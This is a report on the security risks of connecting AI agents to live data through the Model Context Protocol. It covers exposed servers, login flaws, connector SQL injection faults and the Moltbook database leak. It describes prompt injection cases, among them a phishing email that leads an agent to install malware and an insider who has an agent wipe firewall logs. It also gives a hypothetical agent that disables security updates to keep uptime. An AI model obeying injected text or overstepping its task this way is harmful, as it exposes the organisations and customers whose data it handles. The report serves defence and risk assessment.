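# Security risks of connecting AI agents to critical infrastructure and production data before adequate controls exist

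## How an AI agent is connected to live data and infrastructure

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human intervention. Organisations increasingly give agents access to production systems, the live systems and data that they and their customers depend on, as well as to staging systems, which are test copies where mistakes do little harm. Some agents also reach operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. Much OT is part of critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would quickly harm the public. However, OT also runs sites that few people would call critical, such as biscuit factories, and critical infrastructure includes services that move nothing physical, such as payments networks.

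An AI agent with access to a live system can expose, change or destroy what is in it at software speed. The concern is that organisations are connecting agents to such systems before they have the ordinary controls that would limit the damage. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, says of MCP, the most widely used standard for these connections, that its "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model".

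### From answering to acting

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. It may write a good database query for finding late orders, but a person has to run the query and paste the result back. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a model without access to the real system guesses at what is missing, and a wrong guess can waste hours.

In an AI agent, software around the model runs queries and returns the results to the model, which then determines the next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an agent as a model together with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. The guidance contrasts this with generative AI, whose output is usually for a human to use or act on.

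When people ran queries themselves, they also read them first. This was an unplanned safety check, and it disappears once an agent runs queries by itself. In some products, agents already run a sizeable share of queries. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reported in the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's July 2026 release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries on Honeycomb's service each month.

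### Hosts, clients and servers

A connector is software that lets an agent send requests to another system, such as a database or cloud account. Developers can write one from scratch for each pairing of application and system, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. MCP's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits. Automated builds probably make up a good part of that total, so it reflects activity better than the number of users.

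Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It manages the model and the conversation, and it is responsible for consent and security policy. The host contains one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. An MCP server is a connector built to the standard. It offers tools (actions the model can request), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates).

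The Model Context Protocol's designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they left the complicated duties to the host application. They also wanted to isolate servers, so that no server could read the whole conversation or see into another server. This isolation is limited because the model can use all the connected servers. According to the protocol's documentation, the application merges the tools from every connected server into one list for the model. If the model reads a customer's address through one server and then includes it in a call to another, the second server receives the address even though the two servers never communicated.

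### One request, followed through

Suppose an online retailer has put an MCP server in front of its order database, and a manager there asks an agent, "How many orders shipped late last month?" The retailer can add a check at every step between the question and the answer.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. Each tool comes with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. One tool might run queries and another might cancel orders. The server can tailor this list to the caller's permissions, so that a manager who only needs reports never gets the cancelling tool.

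2. The host gives the model the question and the list of tools. The model picks the query tool and writes a query. At this point nothing has touched the database, since the model has only produced a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The host can show that text to the manager and wait for a yes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, a person should always be able to refuse a call.

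3. The client sends the call to the server. Here the server can check who is making the request (authentication) and decide what that requester may do (authorization). The usual evidence is an access token, a string that software presents in place of a password. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, perhaps reading orders but not altering them. For servers on a network, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard by which a user grants an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. A server that follows Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the token is genuine but too narrow for the call, the server should refuse and name the scope the call needs.

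4. The server checks that the inputs are valid and passes the query to the database, typically through a database account of its own. The permissions on that account are the last barrier, and they hold however badly the model, the host or the server has behaved. If the account can only read, no query can delete an order. If it is an administrator's account, everything depends on the earlier checks.

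5. The result travels back through the server and client to the host, which adds it to the text the model is working from. It is easy to forget a check here because the data is coming in rather than going out. A bare count is harmless. But if the result includes free text, such as customers' delivery notes, it opens the way to prompt injection: text in material an AI system reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. The NSA advice is to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.

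6. The model writes its answer or makes another call. If the query failed because of a badly formatted date, the client should pass the error to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, and the manager may never hear of it. A log of each call, its inputs and the identity behind it lets someone reconstruct the sequence later.

The number of these checks in a deployment depends on who built it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, servers "must" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but asking the user to confirm a sensitive operation is only a "should". Authorization as a whole is optional, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that servers "implement proper access controls". The documentation strongly recommends authorization for servers that reach personal data such as emails and databases, but operators can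 still run a server without it. The NSA paper quotes the standard's own documentation, which acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made it easier to build tools that check with the user before acting. A server can now answer a call with a question for the user, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached, so neither side has to hold a connection open while waiting. In comments the protocol's maintainers published with the release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gave "a query that would delete data" as an example of something Supabase's tools could now confirm first.

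### A server on the user's machine, or on a network

An MCP server can run on the user's computer or as a network service, and the security boundary is in a different place in each case.

In the local arrangement, the host starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages directly, without a network, so a stranger on the internet cannot reach the server. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes such a server as sharing the host's trust boundary, so whoever controls the host already controls the server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers initially had this local setting in mind. A login between two programs on one person's laptop would have added little protection.

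A networked MCP server needs the same defences as any other web application. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, points out that developers often put MCP servers on commodity hosting platforms, which assign public addresses and do not themselves require a login. Unless the developer adds access controls, anyone on the internet can send the server requests, including a request for the list of tools it offers. The MCP standard's login rules have expanded considerably since the first release, but moving a server built for a laptop to the cloud does not make it comply with them.

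Local servers can also be unsafe because they run with the user's permissions and can reach the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server, or a bug in a legitimate one, could cause irrecoverable data loss on the machine. A local server also gets its credentials from its environment, such as a key in the computer's settings. That key may open a remote production database, so the damage may extend beyond the user's machine.

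### The basic controls

The controls at issue are mostly old ones, and security teams would expect to find them around any software that touches production.

- A login requirement, so that the connector authenticates every caller before it answers.
- Network isolation, so that strangers cannot reach the connector and the connector can reach only the systems it needs. The NSA also recommends filtering outbound traffic, which makes it harder for data to leave.
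- Narrow and short-lived permissions. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance adds a time limit: credentials should expire when the job is done. MCP's security guidance suggests starting with low-risk read access and adding scopes as the need arises, because a thief who steals an all-purpose token gets everything it opens.
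- Human approval of destructive actions, such as deleting important records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no say in it.
- Independent backups, meaning copies that the agent's own credentials cannot alter or erase. A soft delete, which can be reversed for a set period before the data is destroyed, is useful but no substitute, particularly if the same credentials can also empty the bin.
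- Logs of which identity called which tool with what inputs, stored where the agent cannot edit them.

User approval is probably a weaker safeguard than it seems. The NSA notes that a server a user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without triggering a new consent request. A manager who has clicked "allow" on forty harmless queries may also not read the next one.

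### Three routes to harm

An outsider can use the connection directly, without any AI, by sending the connector the same requests an agent would send. Zhou and colleagues found a server for customer records, meant for internal use, that its owner had mistakenly left without a login, so anyone able to connect could query the records. The direct remedies are a login requirement and network isolation.

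An outsider can also mislead the agent without attacking the connector. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker hides instructions in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the inbox downloads malware. Requiring a login does not prevent this, because the agent has already logged in legitimately. The attack may also go unnoticed in the logs, because they show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

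An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. The same guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. An agent might also mistake the production database for the staging copy. A filter for hostile instructions would not catch either mistake, because neither is caused by such instructions.

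Some cases will fit more than one category. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. This could be classed as a misled agent or as a failure to check who was asking, but in either case the agent could delete the logs only because it had a permission that patching did not require. Narrow permissions are the only control on the list that limits damage in advance on all three routes. Backups also help whatever the cause, but they only restore data that has been lost or altered, and do not help once someone has copied a customer list.

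## Connectors that answer requests from strangers

An outsider can use a connector directly only if it is reachable from the internet and accepts requests without authenticating the sender. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes users running early MCP servers on their own machines, so most of those servers were not reachable from the internet.

### How a private tool gets a public address

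A typical exposure probably happens in small, sensible steps. A developer writes an MCP server for personal use, without a login. Later a colleague or an agent in the cloud needs to use it, so the developer switches it to HTTP, the protocol used for ordinary web traffic, and uploads it to a public hosting platform. The server works fine without a login, so nothing reminds the developer that it lacks one.

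Padilla calls this gap structural and blames the defaults. The easiest way to create a network server leaves out authentication, and the development kits do not require it. Padilla compares MCP with Elasticsearch and Redis, two data stores that originally accepted unauthenticated network connections by default and needed large clean-ups afterwards. Padilla proposes reversing the default, so that a developer has to take a deliberate step to run a network server without OAuth.

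A server can also become reachable without anyone uploading it. A program can be set to accept network connections either only from its own machine or from any network the machine has joined. The wider setting may do no harm on an office laptop behind a firewall, but on a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, it lets anyone connect.

### Five revisions of the login rules

The first specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024), from November 2024, had no login system. Authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", although clients and servers could agree on a scheme of their own. The Model Context Protocol page on network connections did carry a security warning with three rules:

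- Servers MUST check which website a request came from. This protects a local server from a malicious page open in the user's browser.
- Local servers SHOULD listen only to their own machine.
- Servers SHOULD "implement proper authentication for all connections".

In standards of this sort, a capitalized MUST is binding, SHOULD is a recommendation that a developer may depart from with good reason, and MAY or OPTIONAL leaves the choice to the developer.

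In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a new way of running servers over HTTP and an optional authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) kept authorization optional but separated issuing tokens from checking them. An MCP server became an OAuth "resource server", which accepts or rejects tokens issued by a separate authorization server. Clients also had to name the server for which they wanted a token, so that a malicious server could not obtain one that worked elsewhere.

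OAuth traditionally expects the developer of an application to register it in advance with each service. This is impractical when any of many AI applications may connect to any of thousands of servers. Many deployments had instead used dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself automatically on first contact. In November 2025 the maintainers recommended a different mechanism, the Client ID Metadata Document (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The client identifies itself with a web address that hosts a short description of the application, including the addresses to which a sign-in may return its result. The authorization server fetches the description and checks the request against it. Automatic registration remained as a fallback.

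Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which accompanied the July 2026 revision, deprecates automatic registration. Deprecated features stay in the standard for at least twelve months, so automatic registration will remain available until at least July 2027. The revision also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies one, and prohibits them from reusing one server's credentials with another.

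The rules for servers that use OAuth have become much stricter, but no revision has required servers to use OAuth. Authorization is OPTIONAL in the Model Context Protocol text of July 2026, as it was in the previous three versions. The maintainers' Model Context Protocol draft on HTTP connections still has the three rules from 2024 and only recommends authentication ("SHOULD").

The two main studies of exposed servers disagree about whether the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires OAuth. Padilla correctly describes it as optional. A server on HTTP SHOULD follow MCP's authorization text, but the many MUST rules in that text apply only to those who choose to support it, and the MCP overview adds that clients and servers MAY negotiate their own schemes instead. Zhou and colleagues write that the March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 "the mandatory framework for HTTP-based authentication flows",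 which is accurate only for developers who have already decided to implement MCP's own framework.

An optional login is defensible for some servers, such as a connector that answers questions about public documentation, which people can already read online without logging in. But the same default also applies to connectors in front of customer databases, where it is a problem.

### A scan of 7,973 live servers

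Zhou and colleagues, at two Chinese universities, published the larger of the two studies in May 2026. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index devices and services on the public internet, for features typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidates with distinct combinations of address and port. They sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP conversation and counted the 7,973 that replied in the correct form as live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

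Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) required a static token or API key, a fixed string that works much like a shared password. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The 40.55% figure is good evidence that open servers are common, but it doesn't measure how many put something valuable at risk. The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were test or demonstration deployments that did not appear to hold sensitive data. The exception was the customer-records server. The researchers do not report how many servers they looked at, so readers cannot calculate what share held sensitive data.

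The figure also counts endpoints rather than organisations or distinct services. When the researchers later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 (35%) as redundant, for example because one service was running in several places. If the open servers contain a similar share of duplicates, the 3,233 would be a little over 2,000 distinct services. A smaller error makes the figure too low, since 32 of the 1,118 servers classed as using OAuth turned out to need no login.

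Finally, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their two search engines may have missed servers behind firewalls, on private networks or behind content delivery networks, which stand between a website and its visitors. A careful company would probably put its production connectors in those places. The 40.55% therefore describes only publicly indexed servers, and the share among all MCP servers is likely to be lower.

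### Flaws in the logins

The researchers then tested the OAuth logins on only 119 of the 2,428 servers, and found at least one flaw in each.

Most of the reduction came from keeping only the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, because the researchers could not automate their tests on servers that required manual registration. They then removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that needed no login. Another 573 were untestable: 316 had strict corporate access controls, 207 had connection or execution failures, and 50 did not support automatic registration after all. The researchers also excluded seven that behaved abnormally, completing the sign-in step without any user action.

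The researchers confirmed 325 flaws by hand in the remaining 119 servers. (Their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, but the difference is too small to matter here.) They sorted the flaws into four categories, and a server could have flaws in more than one.

- **Registration (115 servers).** Nearly all of these servers let any anonymous program register and choose any internet address as the place to send the result of a sign-in. A user who approved what looked like an ordinary request could give an attacker access to the account.
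- **Clients on users' devices (102 servers).** An AI application on a laptop cannot reliably keep a permanent secret. OAuth therefore has a one-time proof, called PKCE, that ties the end of a sign-in to the program that began it. 81 servers did not insist on this proof or accepted a weak form of it, and 72 did not show users where their approval would go.
- **Delegated access (18 servers).** Many MCP servers sign in to a further service on the user's behalf, so the server has to keep two sign-ins correctly matched. Some servers protected one and not the other, or trusted routing information that an outsider could alter.
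- **Ordinary OAuth mistakes (34 servers).** These include checking the return address too loosely and accepting a single-use code twice.

The selection of servers partly explains why all 119 failed. Careless automatic registration was the most common flaw, and the researchers had chosen only servers with automatic registration. The result therefore cannot be extended to the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise it, nor to the 316 behind corporate controls, which may well be better run. Selection does not explain the flaws that 102 of the 119 servers had in how they handled clients on users' devices, because those flaws have nothing to do with registration.

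Flawed OAuth is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The study's attempt to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it. The corresponding flaw affected 68% of the MCP servers, so MCP looks somewhat worse than the wider web on this point, although the samples are not directly comparable.

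These flaws are also harder to exploit than a missing login. In all three attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker has to persuade a legitimate user to open a link and approve something, while a server with no login can be attacked without tricking anyone. But a successful attack on an OAuth login may give the attacker more access, because it reaches whatever the user had connected, such as a workspace full of documents. The researchers did not take over any real accounts. They reported the serious cases to the vendors and obtained nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including one for the customer-records server.

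Their suggested fixes are mostly small. Authorization servers should restrict the return addresses that a new client can register, refuse any sign-in without PKCE, and show users exactly where their approval will be sent. MCP already requires clients to use PKCE, but this does not help if the server also accepts requests without it, since an attacker has no reason to follow the client's rules. The researchers also recommended replacing automatic registration with Client ID Metadata Documents, and the July 2026 revision also points developers to them. Model Context Protocol (2025) warns that, with this newer mechanism, an authorization server that fetches a web address supplied by a stranger could end up sending requests to private systems.

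Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the flaws to how fast MCP changed. Within about a year, it went from no login rules to a detailed framework, and many developers seem to have implemented just enough to make connections work. Use was also growing quickly, with monthly downloads of the development kits up fourfold this year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). So each time the rules were revised, more servers were still built to the previous version.

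### A smaller study that tested the tools

In a study published in August 2026, the independent researcher Padilla went beyond checking logins and tested the tools behind them. Candidate servers came from eleven sources, including Shodan, FOFA, public logs of web certificates, software registries and MCP directories. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and tested 414 of them with purpose-built software.

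The tests led to 68 reportable vulnerabilities. These are the paper's most solid results, because Padilla checked each one by hand and reported it to the software's maintainers. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared, and the other 49 were under a 90-day embargo. In one published case, a document-search tool passed users' text straight into a database query, so a caller could change what the query did. In another, a document-processing server would fetch any web address it received, including addresses inside its host's private cloud network. The maintainers fixed both.

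The 68 are vulnerabilities, not servers, so dividing 68 by 414 does not give the share of servers at risk. Padilla warns that the software's automatic findings are estimates, because nobody has yet measured how often it is right. One person did all the manual checking.

#### What "no OAuth" means

Padilla's best-known figure is that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The paper sometimes mistakenly calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth can still block strangers by requiring an API key. In the 21 July run, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. Padilla doesn't give this count for any other run.

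Padilla notes that some tokens offer little protection. In the reported cases, static tokens were often predictable or even empty. But Padilla had already found a vulnerability in each of those cases, so they are a poor guide to the other servers.

The way Padilla chose servers also pushed the 91.8% up. To confirm a server, Padilla's software sent it an opening message without credentials and waited for a normal reply. If the server returned an authentication error instead, Padilla kept it on the list of candidates but did not test it. Under MCP's rules, a server that uses OAuth should return that error when a request has no credentials. The study therefore left out many servers that correctly rejected such requests, and nobody knows how many.

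| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of candidates | Two internet search engines | Eleven sources |
| Live servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 over four runs |
| No credential needed | 3,233 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 in one run (23%) |
| No OAuth | 5,545 (69.55%) | 380 of 414 tested (91.8%) |
| Servers tested for flaws | 119 | 414 |
| Flaws confirmed by hand | 325 in logins | 68 of several types |

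Padilla's sample has more servers without OAuth than Zhou and colleagues' sample, but fewer that require no credential at all. Different search methods could easily explain these differences, and neither sample is random. A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and two-fifths of the MCP servers that outsiders can easily find accept requests from anyone without a credential.

#### Tools that run system commands

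Padilla also counted 687 tool instances that offered to run commands on the server's operating system without authentication. This is the most alarming number in either study, because a stranger who can run commands can often take over the machine. But it counts tools, and one server may offer many of them. The count also relies largely on the tools' names and descriptions. Padilla used the published specifications to confirm that the tools existed, and sent no commands beyond harmless tests.

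The number of servers is much smaller. Padilla rated servers as critical if they allowed unauthenticated command execution, and found 17, 41 and 35 of them in the last three runs. The 41 were about 9% of the servers confirmed in that run. Some may be sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to run other people's code. Even so, in nine days one person found several dozen machines that accept commands from strangers, which is serious.

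#### Servers that disappeared

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone on 24 July. These disappearances cannot show that the servers were deployed without security review. Even a thoroughly reviewed server may vanish because a developer closed a laptop, a test finished or a free hosting plan put it to sleep. Padilla's abstract presents the disappearances as a sign of "rapid deployment cycles without security review", though the paper later mentions several of these other explanations.

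Part of the change may also come from the scanning itself. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. The real population is unlikely to have tripled in three days. If the scanner's success rate varied that much while the count was rising, it probably also varied when the count fell.

Of the 41 critical servers, 9 (22%) disappeared, compared with 44% of the others. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the most dangerous servers seem to last longer than average. Padilla suggests that they support real work rather than experiments, which is plausible but untested.

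#### How many servers are there?

Nobody has a reliable total. Padilla cites a search on Censys, another index of the internet, that returned about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026, and treats this as a minimum. The true number could be higher, because all these methods miss private networks, or lower, because search results include endpoints that are dead, duplicated or not MCP at all. Only 28% of Zhou and colleagues' candidates were live MCP servers, and in Padilla's runs the share was between 4% and 12%. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 servers, the largest number that either study checked directly.

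### Faults in the connector's own code

A login restricts who can call a connector, but what a caller can make it do depends on the connector's code. MCP does little to control this. According to Stack Overflow's introduction for developers (2026), the specification doesn't even cover how an MCP server logs in to the systems behind it, though the server needs a way to do so.

Akamai, which sells web infrastructure and security services, used an automated, AI-supported tool to review how about 300 official MCP servers authenticated callers and passed commands to the systems behind them. Its researchers disclosed vulnerabilities in three database connectors. PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)* dates the research to 13 May 2026.

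**Apache Doris** is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly. Its connector was the most carefully designed of the three. It verified each caller's identity, assigned the caller one of four clearance levels and checked every query before running it. But it added one input, the database name, to the front of the query without checking it, and the checker examined only the first part of the combined query. A caller could therefore get past the restrictions with SQL injection, in which a database runs text that it should have treated as data. Akamai reported the fault to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Doris, on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December.

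According to Akamai, an attacker with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the victim's database. But Apache's public notice, *CVE-2025-66335* by Chen (2026), rates the fault as moderate, possibly because an attacker first needs that access.

In June 2026 Apache announced another SQL injection fault in the same connector. *CVE-2025-66336* (Kirs, 2026) rates it as important. It also involved the name of a database, but this time the connector ran the query without passing on the caller's permissions. *Apache Doris security advisories* (Apache Software Foundation) credits a different reporter for this fault and recommends upgrading to version 0.6.1 or later for both.

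**Apache Pinot** analyses continuous streams of data, such as users' activity on a website. In HTTP mode, its connector, made by StarTree, listened on every network interface and had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could query the database. It checked only that each query began with the SQL keyword for reading data. The vulnerability scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. Akamai warns that an attacker could take over the whole database, although the most direct effect of the weakness it describes is to let an attacker read any table.

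StarTree added an OAuth option on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Akamai made contact. The fix is incomplete because operators have to enable the option and, according to Akamai, the weak query check is still in the code.

**Alibaba RDS** is a service for running databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL. One component of its connector also listened on every network interface and answered without a login. It could reveal the names and structure of tables, though Akamai does not report that it exposed the records inside them. Those details are less damaging than the records, but they would help an attacker who later found another way in. Akamai contacted Alibaba on 17 November 2025. Eight days later Alibaba decided not to patch the fault, which it classed as "not applicable". Akamai then reported the fault to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure between researchers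 and vendors. Akamai lists all versions of the connector as affected.

The three cases show that official connectors from established projects can contain errors that web developers have known about for decades. They do not establish Akamai's claim that the connectors are "representative samples of a broader problem", because three out of about 300 is 1%, and Akamai gives no figures for the rest. An automated review will also have missed some faults.

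The connectors' flaws also need different fixes. A compulsory login would have kept strangers out of the Pinot and Alibaba connectors but would not have fixed the Doris connector, which already had one. Akamai recommends that connectors also check every input on the server and have only the database access they need. A read-only database account would have limited an injected command in Doris to reading data.

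## What data and systems have been found exposed

A stranger with read-only access to a database can still do serious harm if it holds medical histories or home addresses. Most scans of open connectors only count servers and don't examine the data behind them. In a study published on 13 July 2026, UpGuard's researchers looked at the data itself (UpGuard, 2026). The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding exposures.

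### Databases behind DBHub

DBHub, an open-source MCP server made by the database company Bytebase, connects agents to five common SQL databases. Bytebase's introductory page, *DBHub*, lists local development as the tool's first purpose, but DBHub can also run over HTTP. According to UpGuard, the HTTP interface has no login, and someone had pointed this out on GitHub a year earlier.

UpGuard found 31 DBHub instances on the public internet. Of these, 25 (81%) could run SQL queries, and the researchers sampled data from 22, across a wide range of industries. Several held personal information and medical records, and two held plain-text API credentials for other services. UpGuard notified the organisations whose systems held personal information, but it does not report how many systems held it or how many people the records described.

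These numbers are small. *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), an April scan by Censys, another security vendor, counted 52 DBHub services. The two scans may have used different counting methods, or some owners may have closed their servers before July.

### A public connector between private systems

A clinic might keep its patient database on a private network, run its AI model privately, and connect the two through DBHub. DBHub needs network access to the database and a password for it. If the clinic gives DBHub a public address and leaves its network port open, anyone can send it a query, and DBHub will log in with its own password and pass the query on. The database can't distinguish an outsider's query from a legitimate one, because both arrive as valid requests from a trusted program. Keeping the AI model private doesn't prevent this, because the outsider can query DBHub without using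 the model.

DBHub also supports encrypted connections to the database. Encryption stops outsiders from reading traffic between the two, but it doesn't stop a stranger from sending a query through DBHub itself.

Sending that query takes no special software, because DBHub has a web interface with a text box and a button to run the query. UpGuard suspects that some operators do not realise it is there. The interface also lists recent queries, by default the last 100. DBHub's security documentation advises operators to check this list for suspicious activity, which is sensible on a private network. On a public one, an intruder can also use the list to see how the owner uses the database and where the valuable data might be.

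### What read-only mode and row limits protect

DBHub's read-only mode prevents anyone from altering or deleting data through the connector. DBHub checks each statement in a query against a list of permitted operations and refuses any that aren't on it. It also limits how many rows a query can return and how long a query can run.

None of these guardrails keeps data confidential. Read-only mode still lets a thief read medical records. One example in DBHub's documentation sets the row limit at 1,000, and a single query that returned a thousand patients' records would be a serious breach. The limit also applies to each query, so it doesn't cap what one person can collect over time. Bytebase describes the purpose of the guardrails as "to prevent runaway operations". They are meant for mistakes by a legitimate agent, and they are useful for that.

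Operators may also have to switch on protections such as read-only mode. DBHub's list of startup options shows that mode as off by default, although Bytebase offers a one-click version that is read-only. UpGuard does not report how many of the 25 systems had it on, so it is unclear how many would have let a stranger change records as well as read them.

A login and a private network protect confidentiality by limiting who can query the database. To limit what they can retrieve, the operator can give DBHub a database account that can read only certain tables, or replace the general query tool with fixed queries. One fixed query in the documentation returns 30 days of revenue totals, so a stranger who reached that tool would learn the company's sales figures but no customer names.

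### Why UpGuard found so much more than earlier studies

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one customer-records server gave access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The fault is catalogued as CVE-2025-61510.

UpGuard, by contrast, obtained data from 22 of 31 systems (71%). The results differ mainly because the teams searched for different things. Zhou and colleagues looked for any MCP server, and according to UpGuard, most public ones only give agents a more convenient way to use services that are already public. Censys, for example, found 69 servers named "weather". UpGuard looked for DBHub, which connects agents to databases, so anyone running it has probably attached one.

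The two studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues checked whether a server held sensitive data, while UpGuard's 71% is the share of systems from which it could sample any data at all. DBHub has a demonstration mode with a bundled employee database, which could be mistaken at a glance for real personnel data. UpGuard describes most of the instances as connected to real production data but does not explain how it ruled out demonstrations. The closest match to Zhou and colleagues' test is the "several" systems with personal and medical records. Even three such systems would be about 10% of the DBHub instances, which is probably well above the rate for MCP servers in general.

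UpGuard's percentages should not be applied to other database connectors. On 28 April 2026, Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services, of which 1,056 (8%) advertised direct access to a database. Censys read the services' lists of tools but did not run any of the tools. Its researcher hoped, but did not claim to know, that many of the 1,056 were templates with no real database attached.

### Moltbook

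The largest exposure recorded here was at Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and message each other, and did not involve an MCP server. Moltbook's founder said publicly that AI had written all of its code. In early 2026, when the site was attracting a great deal of attention, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly and the cloud-security company Wiz independently discovered that its production database was open to anyone. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported O'Reilly's discovery, and Wiz published a fuller account.

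*Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz researchers found a database key within minutes in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Moltbook used the hosted database service Supabase, which is designed so that applications can publish this kind of key. A separate setting, row-level security, determines which records someone with the key can see or change. Moltbook had not set it up, so anyone with the public key could see and change records as an administrator could.

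About 4.75 million records were open, including:

- Access tokens for 1.5 million agents. Anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. The agents had only about 17,000 human owners, so the number of people affected was far smaller than the number of tokens.
- About 35,000 email addresses. Most of them came from a list of people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers.
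- 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained keys for outside services, including OpenAI's, which the agents had shared in plain text.

Outsiders could also write to the database, which Wiz confirmed by editing an existing post on the live site. Thousands of agents were reading the posts, so an attacker could easily have given instructions to other people's agents by editing any post.

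Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's first fix, 83 minutes later, closed the tables that held agents' tokens and owners' details. A second fix closed the private messages. Wiz then found that outsiders could still change posts, and after the third fix it found more open tables, including the one with the early-access list. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00 on 1 February, just under three hours after the report. The response was quick, but closing tables one at a time left others open in the meantime. If the database had denied access by default, a forgotten table would have stayed private.

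In SecurityBrief UK's *AI agents expose risks in insecure default databases* (2026), Blair Rampling of Percona, a company that supports open-source databases, argued that exposing an agent platform's database is worse than an ordinary leak. Rampling called it "a control plane compromise", meaning that the intruder gains control of the agents as well as their data. This is partly right for Moltbook. The tokens gave control of an agent's account on the site, but there is no sign that they gave control of the computer the agent ran on. The same fault would matter much more on a platform whose agents manage cloud accounts or payments.

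### The findings by consequence

Some findings rest only on a tool's name or code, and these are much weaker than findings based on data that researchers saw. For example, one server in Censys's scan had a name suggesting a company's production system and offered what looked like a collection of API keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy or an invented test. Copies can also inflate the counts. Censys put 322 services under "civic and government", and nearly all of them appear to belong to one family of 319 regional deployments with identical tools.

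*Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, by another security vendor, TrendAI, uses both tool names and code as evidence. TrendAI found 1,467 exposed servers, including 70 hosts with a tool for running SQL, and separately analysed the source code of more than 19,000 MCP servers.

| Type of exposure | Seen by researchers | Inferred from tools or code |
|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Over 5,000 customer records (Zhou and colleagues); several DBHub systems (UpGuard); about 35,000 email addresses (Wiz) | 43 services for managing customer contacts and 56 for personnel and recruitment (Censys) |
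| Health records | Medical records behind DBHub, number of systems not given (UpGuard) | At least three servers with a tool for patients' notes (TrendAI); 41 healthcare services (Censys) |
| Credentials | Plain-text keys on two DBHub systems (UpGuard); 1.5 million agent tokens and some outside keys (Wiz) | 48% of the server code analysed recommends keeping secrets in plain-text files (TrendAI) |
| Ability to change or run things | Editing of live posts (Wiz) | 687 services offering control of a computer system (Censys) |

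**Personal records** are the best documented of the four, and the customer-records server is the clearest case. The researchers who examined it do not appear to sell security products, they describe the fields they could reach, and the fault has a public catalogue number. Criminals could also use a list of names, phone numbers and addresses for fraud without any further break-in.

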